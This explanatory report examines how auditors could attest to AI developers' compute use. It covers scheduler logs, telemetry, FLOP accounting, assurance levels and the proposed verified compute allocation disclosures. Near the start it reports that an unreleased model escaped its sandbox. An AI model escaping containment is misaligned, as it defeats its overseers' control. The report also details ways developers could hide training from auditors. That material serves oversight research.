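# Third-party attestation of how an AI developer's compute clusters are used

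## What an AI cluster records about its own work

Third-party attestation of compute use is a proposed way of checking what an AI developer does with its compute, the processing capacity of its chips. The developer makes a claim about how it used its chips, and an outside person or firm (the attestor) examines the evidence. The attestor then signs a statement, called the attestation, on whether the claim meets stated criteria. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models, appears to have completed such an attestation.

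Two developers have recently paused or delayed training, which gives outsiders something to check. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January" in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

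Rivals can read these announcements but cannot see inside the data centers. Monitoring electricity use would not help much, since chips freed from a postponed training run normally go to other work and keep drawing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular audited reports of compute use. Their example developer uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent for capabilities R&D, the research and training that make its models more capable. An auditor testing such figures would have to start from the records the machines and their operators already produce.

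### Clusters and what they do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a single computer in a data center, which may hold several AI chips, and a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work on one task together. The links matter because a large training run splits one calculation across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a relatively small Japanese cluster of the same name. The cluster has 100 nodes with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, a fast network that lets chips in different nodes exchange data directly, and two petabytes of shared storage on a separate network. Companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have training clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a Chinese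 model.

Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. Its first and usually largest phase, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text. Inference runs the model to produce outputs, including every answer to a customer, without changing the weights. Besides pretraining models and answering customers, developers use a good deal of computation to try out designs on small models, refine a trained model on a smaller dataset, test it, and generate data for the next one.

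Most of these research jobs are small. On SAKURAONE, a cluster that a single project used to adapt language models to medicine, 76.9 percent of jobs ran on one node and used 1.8 percent of the chip time. Jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3 percent of jobs but used 73.3 percent of the chip time. An attestor who sampled log entries at random would therefore mostly select small jobs that used little of the chip time.

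### Chip-hours and FLOP

A chip-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour. Konishi and colleagues calculate a job's chip-hours by multiplying its running time by the number of chips it held, regardless of what the chips were doing. They cite the 2022 language model BLOOM, whose training occupied 384 chips for three and a half months and used about 1.08 million chip-hours. The unit is easy to count but doesn't account for differences between chips. BLOOM was trained on Nvidia A100s, and the newer H100s do roughly two to three times as much language-model work per hour.

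A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, and a training run's size is its total FLOP. (FLOP per second is a speed, which describes how much capacity someone has at a given moment.) *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for getting from one unit to the other:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization here is the fraction of its peak speed that the chip reached. If nobody measured it, the same paper allows a default assumption or an estimate from power draw, and the result is then only as accurate as that assumption or estimate. Even careful people can disagree about the total, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when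 the chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

### Two jobs and their traces

A hypothetical developer trains a model on 4,096 chips for 20 days. A researcher saves the training code and its settings in the company's code repository, which keeps a dated history of every change. The researcher then submits the job to a job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. Common schedulers include Slurm, Kubernetes and Google's in-house Borg. Operators can configure Slurm to record every job and every step within a job in a text file or a database, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, part of the manual from Slurm's developer, SchedMD. A typical entry holds a job number, whatever job name the researcher typed, the account to charge, the hardware assigned, the start and end times and how the job ended.

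Once the job starts, each node can produce telemetry, readings of a chip's activity that reveal neither code nor data. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, collected such readings every second for 31 days from 756 chips at a university. They logged power draw, clock speed, the activity of the arithmetic and memory units, and traffic over the links, and they stored the scheduler's job number with each reading to match it to a job. The activity readings make up the utilization record, a measurement of how busy a chip was over time. The team discarded samples that it could not reliably match to a job, which is reasonable in a study of energy use, but an attestor would want to know about those samples.

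Training also leaves records in the storage system. The job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume, and SAKURAONE's designers planned for a model of 70 billion weights to write several terabytes every hour. If a chip fails on the ninth day, just before an hourly save, the job returns to its last checkpoint and loses nearly 4,096 chip-hours of work. Google's efficiency accounting, described in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), does not count this lost work as productive time, although the job occupied the chips. If the researcher resubmits the work as a new job, the scheduler log holds two entries for one training run.

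Network records are harder to match to a job. A counter on a node's network port records the traffic of whichever job holds the node, but a switch adds up the traffic of everything connected to it. When Konishi and colleagues tried to read one job's traffic from SAKURAONE's switches, a second job in the same part of the cluster inflated the count.

If the developer rents its chips, the last record is the cloud company's invoice, which lists 4,096 chips × 480 hours = 1,966,080 chip-hours. With an assumed peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the formula gives about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That utilization is close to the 36 to 41 percent that SAKURAONE reached in test runs of large-scale training.

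The developer's other job, answering customers' requests, uses 512 chips for 90 days, or 1,105,920 chip-hours. The storage log shows one large read, when the chips load the weights, and little writing afterwards. Requests arrive from the internet all day, whereas a training run has limited outside traffic. Chip activity rises and falls with customer demand, while training keeps it fairly constant. Researchers have built classifiers that use such differences. The serving software can also keep its own log, with one line per request.

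### Who holds the records, and for how long

| Record | Who creates it | Who could alter it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | The scheduler, as the cluster's operator configured it | The operator's administrators; users pick the job names | The operator decides; a few months to about three years in the cases below |
| Utilization records and chip telemetry | Monitoring software on each node | Anyone with administrator rights on the node; users can change the workload itself | The operator decides; there is no common standard |
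| Network and storage logs | Switches, network cards and storage servers | Network and storage administrators | The operator decides, and often thins out the detail with age |
| Code repository | The developer's staff | The developer's administrators, who can rewrite the history, though older copies would expose the change | Indefinitely, unless someone deletes it |
| Cloud invoice | The cloud company | The cloud company; its customer hardly at all | Years, for tax and accounting reasons |

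Heim and colleagues, who interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies, judged that billing data is highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Readings from the chips are less reliable evidence because a customer could change a workload to make them misleading, though this would probably slow the workload. An attestor would most like to see the code, data and training settings, but cloud companies generally cannot retain or inspect these, by design.

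This ranking depends on the operator and the developer being different companies, but some leading developers run their own data centers. In that case, the developer making the claim administers every record in the table except the invoice, and there may be no invoice. An invoice, where one exists, is the hardest record to fake but also the least informative, because it lists hours and hardware but not what they were used for.

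Job records are poorly retained, mostly because operators have little interest in keeping them. Slurm's operators set when the database deletes old jobs, and SchedMD notes that by default it does not archive them first. In a support request, SchedMD's *not enough job data stored in slurm database* (2023), a university user searched for jobs from the previous year and found none, because the database held only a few months of records. Young (2024), in *Manually initiating a DB purge*, wanted to cut three years of job records to one because "we do not have any need to actually track anything". Slurm can also store the script that launched each job, and an attestor could learn far more from it than from the job's name, but storing it is optional. A mailing-list post, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, welcomes a new setting for deleting these scripts because they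 used to accumulate without limit.

These are modest installations, and a frontier developer may well keep more. Its tools may also differ. Meta has used Slurm for large training clusters, while OpenAI and Anthropic have used Kubernetes. Cost is not a good reason to keep less. Lei and colleagues collected between 20 and 100 megabytes of telemetry per server per day, after compression. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would produce at most 1.25 terabytes a day, less than one of the hourly checkpoints SAKURAONE was built to store. But someone has to decide to keep the telemetry before the period in question begins, and has to keep all of it. Lei and colleagues let users exclude their jobs from collection with a flag, which was considerate in a university study but would leave a gap in an audit.

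### One allocation, many uses

A batch job such as a training run has a beginning, an end and usually one purpose, so one line in a scheduler log describes it fairly well. But the log also uses a single line for 90 days of the serving deployment.

Suppose customers are few between midnight and eight in the morning, and the research team uses those hours to send its own prompts to the same 512 chips and collect the answers as training material for the next model. No job starts or ends, so the scheduler records no change, and the log still counts those hours as customer service. They make up a third of the deployment's time, or 368,640 chip-hours. In the log, training accounts for 64 percent of the chip-hours used by the two invented jobs. Counting the night work as research raises model development's share to 76 percent.

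Balamurugan and Bush (2026) ran into this limit in *OmniPilot*, even though nobody was hiding anything. They gathered the records of 500,000 Slurm jobs at Harvard to predict how fast language models would run across the whole cluster, and found the scheduler's data unfit for this because it showed how a job had used a chip but not what had run there. In the invented case, the place to look for the night work is the request log, which the serving software writes and the scheduler does not receive.

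### Allocated and busy

Schedulers commonly give a job exclusive use of whole chips until it ends, so a chip can be allocated but idle. Lei and colleagues found that, in jobs of two hours or more, chips had no program loaded for 24 percent of the allocated time, often because the job was still fetching data or preparing. For another 15 percent, a program was loaded but showed almost no activity. The chips worked for the remaining 61 percent. Power draw is an imperfect guide to whether a chip is working, because an idle chip draws more power when a program is loaded. In one job, a chip drew about 110 watts with an idle program loaded and 35 watts with none.

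Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, took readings from 319 chips at another university every tenth of a second. Average use of the chips' processing units was 29 percent, even though the median job asking for several chips waited two days in the queue. They also criticized Nvidia's standard utilization figure, which registers only whether anything is running, so a job on one of an A100's 108 processing units can show as 100 percent. Slow sampling, by contrast, understates activity. Balamurugan and Bush had one reading a minute, and averages over whole jobs included the quiet start-up phase. Counting only the time spent serving raised measured activity from 21 to 51 percent.

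University clusters run many student experiments, and a frontier developer has good reason to waste less. In Google's fleet, jobs of every size had all their chips available together more than 95 percent of the time. On SAKURAONE, median utilization was 98.4 percent for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes and 23.4 percent for jobs on a single node. The gap between allocated time and busy time is therefore probably narrow for big training runs and wide for small research jobs and for serving, where chips sit idle when there are too few customer requests.

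The choice of unit can change training's measured share of compute. In the two invented jobs as logged, training took 64 percent of the chip-hours. If the training chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed and the serving chips 10 percent, training performed 88 percent of the FLOP. Both figures are correct, so a developer's promise to hold training below some share of its compute is indefinite unless it names the unit.

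## What an auditor's attestation says and what must be true for it to hold

The main international standard for accountants checking claims about subjects other than past financial results is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) based its own attestation standards on it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016). American accountants already apply the AICPA standards to matters such as a care home's compliance with state rules or the security of a company's computers. The standards also allow them to attest to a claim about chip-hours, though that would be an unusual subject.

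### The parts of an attestation

In an attestation, the developer's management measures its own compute use and the auditor checks the result. Management makes a claim, such as "36 percent of our chip-hours served customers", based on criteria that would have to define the period, the clusters that count and what serving customers means. The auditor then reports, at a stated level of assurance, on whether the claim contains material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to affect readers' decisions. An omission counts as a misstatement, so a developer that left a cluster out of its total could be making a false claim even if every figure it gave was right.

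The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and to be available to readers. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to about the same answer. A promise to avoid "reckless" training would fail this test, but a promise to keep every run below 10²⁵ FLOP could pass it once someone had settled what counts as one run and whether to include the calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

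In the American standards, management also needs a reasonable basis for its claim. The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) gives the example of a fictional day care center that advertises standards above the legal minimum. Its managers have no reasonable basis for the claim, so their accountant can't give an opinion on it and performs a list of agreed checks instead. A developer whose scheduler had deleted all but the last few months of job records would have much the same problem with a claim about the whole year. The AICPA's *Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 21* (2020) introduced an alternative, the direct examination, in which the auditor does the measuring, but the auditor would need the deleted records too.

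An auditor who accepts the claim gives a clean opinion, and one who finds it wrong gives an adverse opinion. If the developer withheld the logs of one small cluster, the auditor might give a qualified opinion, which accepts the claim "except for" that cluster. If the missing logs could undermine the whole claim, the auditor has to resign or issue a disclaimer, which declines to reach any conclusion. If a developer proposes terms so restrictive that a disclaimer looks inevitable, the auditor must normally turn the work down.

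### Remote attestation, safety evaluations and inspections

Remote attestation is a separate, technical process in which a chip or server produces a cryptographic report that proves what software it is running. These reports would be useful evidence for an auditor because a developer's administrators could not edit them as easily as a log. But they cover only the machines that produce them, and the technology isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features built into chips among six possible layers of verification, but reports unsolved technical problems with these features and says that owners might have to replace insecure chips.

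A safety evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, but doesn't show how the developer used its chips. A developer that trained nothing all year could still publish evaluations of an old model. A regulator's inspector might read the same logs as an attestor, but can legally demand them and penalize the developer. An attestor works under a contract, often with the company that made the claim, and can't compel disclosure, so its main leverage is the right to refuse a clean opinion.

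### Levels of assurance

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels. The attestor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the developer's statement is correct in all material respects." Americans call this work an examination, and it provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The IAASB does not attach a percentage to reasonable assurance. The attestor must study the controls over the developer's figures, such as the rules on who may edit the scheduler log. If the conclusion relies on those controls, the attestor must also test whether they worked.

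Limited assurance, which Americans call a review, takes less work than an examination and leads to a negatively worded conclusion: "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." Readers can easily mistake this to mean that the attestor searched thoroughly and found nothing, so the report must also warn that a review gives substantially less assurance than an examination.

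The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that reviewers work mainly by asking questions and comparing figures, though questions alone are not enough. Under the AICPA's proposed rules, a reviewer would not have to obtain evidence that the information they rely on is accurate and complete. This would be a serious weakness in a review of compute use, because a reviewer could accept the scheduler log as complete without evidence that it is, and a rival would worry about jobs missing from that log. The new rules would apply to work beginning on or after June 15, 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

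A third kind of engagement, agreed-upon procedures, gives no assurance. Under *AT Section 201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the client and the report's other named readers agree on the checks, and the attestor reports the findings without an opinion. One finding might read: "We compared the log's total for September with the cloud invoice and found a difference of 212 chip-hours." Readers decide for themselves whether the difference matters. Agreed-upon procedures may be the most realistic format for a first attempt, since nobody has yet agreed on criteria for an opinion about compute use, and a rival's engineers could help choose the checks.

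A developer can seek different levels of assurance for different parts of its claim. The IAASB lets an attestor give a separate conclusion on each part, so one report could offer reasonable assurance about a particular training run and limited assurance about how the rest of the compute was divided.

### A date or a period

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports are probably the attestations technology companies buy most often. They follow an AICPA framework and cover a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. METR evaluates AI models, and its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers its security controls as of August 1, 2025. A Type 2 report also gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, and describes the auditor's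 tests and their results. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announces reports on 188 of Amazon's cloud services over 12 months.

A report covering a single date would be nearly useless for attesting a slowdown, because a developer could stop a training run for the day and resume it the next morning. The report has to cover a period, and the next report has to start where that period ended.

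Even a Type 2 report would not establish how a developer's clusters were used, because the auditor's opinion concerns controls. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* advertises a report of this type for the company's ChatGPT services. A similar report on a scheduler log could establish that only a few administrators were able to edit the log all year. That would make the log better evidence, but readers would still not know what the jobs were.

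### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

Suppose that the developer in the earlier example, with its 4,096 training chips and 512 serving chips, wants a signature under each of these sentences:

1. This job trained the model described in our code repository, on 4,096 chips for 20 days.
2. From September 1 to November 29, 36 percent of the chip-hours we used served customers.
3. No training run in that period exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.
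4. No frontier training took place in that period.

The attestor can check the claim about the single job by comparing the log entry with the launch script, the chips' telemetry and the saved checkpoints. All of this evidence concerns one known job. The claim would still be true if the developer had a secret cluster elsewhere.

The 36 percent is 1,105,920 chip-hours of serving customers divided by 3,072,000 chip-hours in total, so the attestor has to check both numbers. If the total left out a cluster of 1,000 chips that did research for 40 days, the true share would be 27 percent. Leaving out only 40 chips over the same 40 days would change the share by less than half a percentage point, which an attestor could reasonably treat as immaterial. The attestation's wording matters more than an omission that small, because the share could be of the chip-hours used or of those available. If the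 4,096 chips stood idle for the other 70 days, serving customers took 36 percent of the chip-hours used but only 11 percent of those available.

The last two sentences are harder to establish because they are negative. "No run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP" means that every run, on every chip the developer could use, stayed at or below that figure. Confirming that a thousand runs did so is not enough, because a single run above the limit would make the sentence false. Harack, Trager and colleagues make the same point about governments in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A government can easily show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but would struggle to show that no team in the country is doing a certain kind of work.

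A large training run might also appear in the log as several smaller jobs. If the developer trained one model in four successive 20-day jobs, each starting from the previous job's last checkpoint, every job would use 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model would use 1.1 × 10²⁵ in total. Splitting the work into a thousand pieces would disguise it further. Random checks help if the attestor picks chip-hours rather than log entries. If the pieces together used 30 percent of the chip-hours, ten picks would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. Harack and colleagues likewise think that testing only some of the small workloads would be enough to catch a major attempt. But the attestor would have to recognize the piece as part of a larger run, and no sample can include a job that is missing from the log.

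The FLOP limit's one advantage is that a run of that size needs millions of chip-hours, so the attestor can tolerate gaps in the records that are too small to contain one. "No frontier training" sets no minimum size and has no settled meaning. OpenAI's pause applied to frontier training and Anthropic's delay to the main training of its next model, but neither phrase makes clear whether a developer may keep refining an existing model or training small ones to test new designs. An attestor should not sign the fourth sentence until the developer defines frontier training by things that leave evidence, such as FLOP, which would make the claim much like the third.

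### Five conditions

For a negative claim about compute to be true, and to mean what a rival hopes it means, five conditions have to hold.

| Condition | How it could fail at the invented developer |
|---|---|
| The list of facilities is complete | A subsidiary rents 8,000 chips abroad, and nobody adds them to the list |
| The records cover all the chip-hours at those facilities | The log shows the 4,096 chips at work for 20 of the 90 days, and no record shows whether they were idle for the other 70 |
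| The entries describe what ran | A researcher gives a training job the name of a serving test, and the scheduler did not store the launch script |
| Whoever sorts the jobs applies the categories correctly | The research team's night-time prompts, 368,640 chip-hours of them, count as customer service |
| The categories track restraint | The developer keeps every run small and still builds a much more capable model, with better methods |

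Baker and colleagues reached a similar list by asking how states could verify an agreement. States would check that declared uses of compute are as claimed, that the use of known data centers is accounted for and that nobody has hidden data centers. Auditors have also long tested figures for completeness, accuracy and classification. But the evidence for some of these conditions is poor. The list of facilities, for instance, comes from the developer. An attestor has to ask management to confirm in writing that it has supplied all the relevant information, and then compare this assurance with other evidence. SOC 2 permits a company to leave its suppliers' services out of the system it describes, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). An attestation of compute use that followed this practice could omit every chip the developer rents.

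The claim about a single job depends mainly on its log entry being accurate. The claim about the FLOP limit depends on all four conditions in the first four rows of the table. If doubts about the four were independent, an attestor who was 95 percent sure of each would be only 81 percent sure of the claim. In practice the doubts are probably related, since a developer willing to rename a job might also be willing to hide a cluster.

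The claim can be true even if its categories don't track restraint, but it is then less valuable. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could robustly verify that a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations, someone would still have to work out whether that limit addresses the danger. Attestors must reject criteria that are irrelevant to the report's readers, but a FLOP limit could easily be relevant to a rival and still be a poor measure of restraint. An attestor can't solve this problem by vouching for the developer's motives. Harack and colleagues exclude claims about intent from their study because such claims can't be verified.

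### A sample opinion

Here is how an attestor might report on the third claim, in shortened form:

> To the board of the Developer and the readers named in Schedule C: We examined the Developer's statement that, from September 1 to November 29, 2026, no training run at the facilities in Schedule A exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The Developer is responsible for the statement and the records behind it. We are responsible for our opinion. We judged the statement against the definitions in Schedule B. Under these definitions, all jobs that update the same model's weights count as one run, and its FLOP are counted from the day it began. Utilization is assumed to be 40 percent where the Developer did not measure it. We planned our work to obtain reasonable assurance. We compared the scheduler's log with invoices and power readings, tested the controls over the log, and read the code and settings of all large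 jobs and a random selection of small ones. We did not examine other facilities, computation that other companies carried out for the Developer, or any use of inference. The Developer's administrators control most of the records, and several of them acting together might deceive us. In our opinion, the Developer's statement is correct, in all material respects, under the definitions in Schedule B.

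Even if this opinion is correct, the developer could have used the 4,096 chips to train four separate models, one after another, for 80 of the 90 days. The opinion also covers only the facilities on a list that the developer wrote, so it does not rule out a large run elsewhere.

The opinion also does not rule out progress towards a more capable model. The attestor did not examine inference, so the research team could have spent every night generating training data on the serving chips. Better training methods could also have made a run below the limit more productive than last year's run above it.

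The end date is also easy to overlook. A run that started on the 4,096 chips on October 1 would have used about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by November 29, which is within the limit. At the same rate, it would exceed the limit on December 10, but the opinion would still be correct because it doesn't cover anything after its end date.

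## Proposals for audited reports of compute use

An auditor's opinion on one FLOP limit does not cover most of a developer's computing. Some recent proposals ask developers to regularly publish a report on all of their compute use, which an outside auditor would check. The idea draws on earlier plans that relied on cloud companies to keep the records.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments regulate AI developers partly through the companies that rent them chips. These companies would protect models from theft, keep records of each customer's compute use, verify who the customers are and roughly what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments. Airlines, for instance, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

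Heim and colleagues thought a cloud company could probably tell from its billing and technical data whether a large workload was training or inference, and how much compute it used. Without seeing the customer's code and data, the company couldn't tell what data a model was learning from or whether the customer had run a particular evaluation. It could therefore help an attestor check compliance with a FLOP limit, but would struggle to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable.

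President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed officials to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers. Their plan also covers developers that run their own data centers, so that they can't escape the rules by calling their computing internal. These developers would be keeping records on themselves, which is a good reason to bring in an auditor.

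In 2025 the discussion moved to agreements between countries. Harack and colleagues argued that the political prospects of such agreements can depend on whether each country can tell if the others are complying. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Allocation is harder to verify than amount, because an inspector can count chips but needs records to find out how they were used last month.

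### What a developer would log

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the most detailed plan so far in November 2026. The group calls the audited report a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Larsen and Dean released the plan quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

The developer would first build a database of every workload it runs. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

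| Workload | Recorded user | Other details | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents that it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | API key or login | Model, amount of text, transcript, whether the output feeds into training | None |
| Internal inference | API key | Model, amount of text, transcript, whether the output feeds into training | Any AI research jobs that it launched |
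| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, amount of text, transcript | The workloads that it monitors |

One sample entry on the Larsen and Dean website attributes 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to a researcher called mchen, and lists the training script and the dataset. Linking jobs to this information matters because AI agents now start many jobs themselves, and an auditor who finds an odd job needs to know where it came from.

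This is much more than a scheduler records. In the earlier example, the scheduler counted the research team's night-time prompts as customer service. A VCAD database would list them as internal inference under the team's own key, with a note that the answers feed into training, though the team could still leave the note off. The database would also hold no transcripts for customers with zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the answers.

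### From a log to a percentage

The sample log mixes chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, whose hours are not comparable. Larsen and Dean would convert everything into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which measures other chips against Nvidia's H100. The conversion can change training's share of compute. The hypothetical developer with 4,096 training chips and 512 serving chips used 64 percent of its raw chip-hours for training. If the serving chips are H100s, that share rises to 78 percent when each training chip counts as two H100s, and to 82 percent when each counts as two and a half.

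There is probably no single correct ratio. Training depends heavily on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while serving customers often depends more on how fast it reads its memory, so a chip that trains twice as fast may not serve customers twice as fast. Larsen and Dean propose that developers publish their ratios, so that rivals can at least see what they assumed.

The developer would next use both AI and human reviewers to sort its workloads into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports these. Research that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work, which is a sensible default because a developer could otherwise keep almost any project out of that category by citing some benefit for safety. Larsen and Dean concede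 that they have no precise definition, and people will certainly dispute the edge cases.

Finally, the developer would estimate its idle compute, meaning chips that are off or not in use, such as spares for replacing failed chips, machines that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. Including idle chips in the total would make percentages refer to the compute available rather than the compute used. The developer would still have to decide whether serving chips count as idle while they wait for customers. Suppose the hypothetical developer's 512 chips had stood unused from midnight to eight instead of working for the research team. Serving customers would then account for 24 percent of the logged chip-hours if the waiting counted as idle, and 36 percent if it counted as service. A developer that wants to look generous to customers would prefer to count it as service.

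### Publication and the auditor's check

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the split every two weeks. If a developer were held to 15 percent over a whole year instead, it could spend nearly eight weeks with all its compute on capabilities R&D, then none for the rest of the year, and still comply. A two-week period leaves little room for this, but it would be demanding for an auditor, since public companies normally have their accounts audited only once a year. A VCAD auditor would probably need staff at the developer all the time, and software to do much of the checking.

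Each report would explain how the developer and the auditor reached the figures, list possible mistakes and discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. The estimate would be valuable to rivals because they could use it to decide for themselves whether the figures were good enough. But ordinary audit opinions don't include such an estimate, and auditors have little practice in producing one for compute.

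The report would also describe about 30 projects not classified as capabilities R&D, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used, so that tiny experiments would not fill the sample. The chance of catching a mislabeled project this way depends mainly on its size. Because the descriptions would be public, outside researchers might also recognize that a supposed safety project is something else, a check that a private audit lacks.

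Larsen and Dean would first have developers publish these reports as part of the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. They would then move the reports to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect the risk of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves.

### The example figures

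Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with an invented developer before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 2 percent for customer traffic used for training seems to be separate from the 19 percent for customer service, even though Larsen and Dean define that traffic as part of customer service. If the 2 percent were included in the 19, the first column would add up to only 98 percent. Their website also gives the total for capabilities as 66 percent before the slowdown and 20 percent after it, which fits if traffic used for training counts as capabilities work, since 64 plus 2 is 66. The 1 percent in the second column follows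 from the same reasoning.

Counting this slice as capabilities work stops a developer from reporting a fall in research when it has only moved its data generation into its public service. The rule also means that a customer conversation can change category months later if the developer decides to train on it, so a two-week report that was correct when published could later become wrong.

In the second column, the developer has moved 46 percent of its compute away from capabilities. Customers get 32 percentage points of this, and the rest is split equally between safeguard classifiers and other R&D. Most goes to customers because serving them earns money, so the slowdown costs the developer less than leaving the chips idle would. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested the company might make a similar shift from R&D to inference,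 though it adds that cynics might expect this of a company better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

### A 6 percent error and a 15 percent cap

Larsen and Dean have in mind a 15 percent cap on capabilities work, lower than the 20 percent in the example. They estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a hypothesized period in which AI systems improve AI very rapidly) by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but they would use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

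Larsen and Dean think that reports produced by their basic method would not be accurate enough to enforce such a cap, because a slowdown would give developers strong reasons to cheat. They identify seven kinds of attack, and the ones that worry them most include using other companies' compute and misclassifying capabilities work. Both can happen without deliberate deception if staff drift towards whatever the rules don't count. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent "even under significant adversarial pressure".

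Their summary of this claim doesn't say whether the 6 percent is a share of the reported figure or of all compute. If it is a share of the reported figure, a developer that reported 15 percent might really be using 15.9 percent. That would be surprisingly precise for a classification with so many edge cases. It is more plausible that the figure means 6 percentage points of all compute, like the other numbers in the disclosure. Then a developer that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. A rival would have to see a report of 9 percent or less to be confident that the true figure was below 15 percent.

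Outsiders could still see a large cut despite an error of 6 points. The fall in the example, from 66 to 20 percent, is nearly eight times that size, too large for any reasonable error to explain. VCAD therefore looks much better suited to a developer that wants to prove it has slowed down a lot than to a regulator that wants to catch a developer slightly over a limit.

A developer with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could also hide the work of 30,000 of them within six percentage points. Under the same assumptions about speed and utilization as before, those chips could perform about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than nine times the training limit in the sample opinion. To rule out a run of that size, an auditor would need to look for the run itself, because it would barely change the published percentages.

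### Whether every slowdown needs these reports

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs VCAD. Some plans limit an input to research, such as compute. Others require a safeguard, such as monitoring of AI agents, and usually restrict an input for developers that haven't adopted it, for example by forbidding large training runs until they do. Under either kind of plan, a developer could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. The auditor therefore has to verify that the visible chips did what the developer claims and that the developer isn't using any others. Lifland considers publication desirable but less important than these two checks.

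He also thinks it would be a mistake to delay training runs without slowing research. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and the developer could use them all at once when training resumed. In the meantime, a competitor might steal them. Slowing research requires knowing how much compute it uses, which a record of large training runs would not show.

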